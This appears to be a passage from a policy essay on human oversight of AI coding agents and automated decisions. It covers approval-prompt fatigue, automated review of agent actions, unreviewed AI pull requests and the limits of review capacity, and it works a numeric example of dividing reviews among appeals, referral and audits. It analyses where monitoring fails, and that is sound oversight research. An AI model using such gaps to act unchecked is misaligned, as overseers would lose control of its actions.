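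An approval prompt is a form of referral in which the agent asks the user for permission before taking certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People seem to use their judgement more when they see the whole plan than when they see one command at a time.

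Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could experience, since nearly every earlier request had been harmless. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and may have taken less care than they would with their own files.

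An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results when it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the check doing well.

Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other workers, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The two figures are compatible, because the survey covered users of many products, and people who turn off the prompts may still watch the agent work. But the survey doesn't show that most users examine each action.

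Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users move from approving actions to watching for problems. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

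More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. An agent that no longer stops for approval gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These questions work like referrals, and they also miss the cases where the agent is wrong but confident, because it will not ask.

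Automated review can remove most requests for human approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has a second agent review requests from Codex, its programming agent. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old arrangement. The second agent allowed 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and asked the user about the other three.

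A person then has three requests to consider instead of 720 and can give each one more attention. But reviewing those three doesn't show whether the reviewing agent was right to allow the 713 requests it approved. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of them. Even if a person read all 713 and found nothing wrong, the true rate of dangerous approvals could still be about 0.4%.

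Later checks are often missing too. Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the program. Amplifying examined 230 pull requests written by AI agents and accepted into established public projects in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and someone may have read the code without leaving a record.

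One person may also supervise several agents at once. Among the most active 10% of users of Cursor, a programming tool, 86.6% had started a conversation with one agent while another was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the middle of the range and that top group.

Hiring more reviewers won't be enough if the number of actions keeps multiplying. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a workload growing by a constant percentage must eventually overtake a review capacity that grows by a constant amount. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a month that need review, rising by 5% each month, and a company can review 2,000, rising by 100 each month. The workload overtakes the capacity in month 35. Doubling the initial capacity to 4,000 delays this by only nine months, to month 44. The paper therefore recommends limiting how fast the workload grows as well as adding reviewers.

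A company can limit the number of approvals by asking for them only when a mistake would be hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and the sample included many products, so the share could be much higher in a particular business. But if it were 0.8%, an agent taking 1,000 actions would need approval for eight of them. The user could also approve the overall plan, and someone could later check a random sample of the remaining actions while they could still be reversed.

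### Dividing 2,000 reviews

Suppose the invented agency can carry out 2,000 reviews a year. It first hears all 480 appeals, because people have a right to them and two-thirds succeed. It then has 1,520 reviews left for decisions nobody appealed.

Suppose the agency refers the 1,000 most doubtful cases to a person before making a decision, and the automated decision would have been wrong in a quarter of them. That is five times the agency's average error rate. Tonneau and colleagues found a much higher concentration for hateful tweets, about 16 times the average, while Saka's original version did no better than chance. If reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, as they did on appeal, they correct 200 of the 250. The agency uses the remaining 520 reviews for random audits, and the auditors again recognise every error.

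| Method | Reviews | Errors corrected | Errors corrected per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 480 | 320 | 67 |
| Referral | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Random audit | 520 | 26 | 5 |
| Total | 2,000 | 546 | 27 |

The agency now corrects 10.9% of its errors, compared with 6.4% through appeals alone. The calculation doesn't account for the few cases that two methods would both find, or for any correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change.

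The 520 audits show the agency that its error rate is 5%, give or take 1.9 points, and whether the decisions its software rates as certain are safe. However, they correct fewer errors than reviews of doubtful cases probably would. If the agency referred another 520 doubtful cases instead, and 15% of those were wrong, reviewers would correct 62 errors rather than 26, a difference of about 36.

The audits could also lead to far more corrections than they make directly. If ten of the 26 errors came from the same outdated salary database, that would suggest about 1,900 similar errors among the 100,000 decisions, although the true number could be anywhere from about 900 to 3,500. Repairing the database and reopening the affected cases would probably correct more errors than all 2,000 reviews.

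This agency should make appealing easier before it expands referral. In the earlier example, simpler forms raised appeals from 480 to 1,280 and corrections from 320 to 640. The extra 800 appeals led to 40 corrections per 100 reviews, twice the rate for referral here. If the agency kept its 520 audits, it would have 200 reviews left for referral, which would correct at least 40 errors. Total corrections would rise from 546 to about 706.

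Other facts would change the division. If the agency's measure of uncertainty were no better than chance, 1,000 referrals would correct only 40 errors, and most of those reviews should go elsewhere. If wrong grants did serious harm, as they might when an agency licenses drivers or doctors, the agency should spend more on referral and audits, which can find them. An agency with new software should audit heavily at first, since it doesn't know where the errors are. It could audit less once the results were stable, but it should never stop, because a change in the law or in a database could cause new errors in decisions to which the software assigns high confidence.

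Almost nobody would use the 480 reviews set aside for appeals against an AI agent's actions. The company running the agent could instead use them to approve irreversible actions in advance. If 0.8% of actions needed this approval, 480 reviews would be enough for 60,000 actions.
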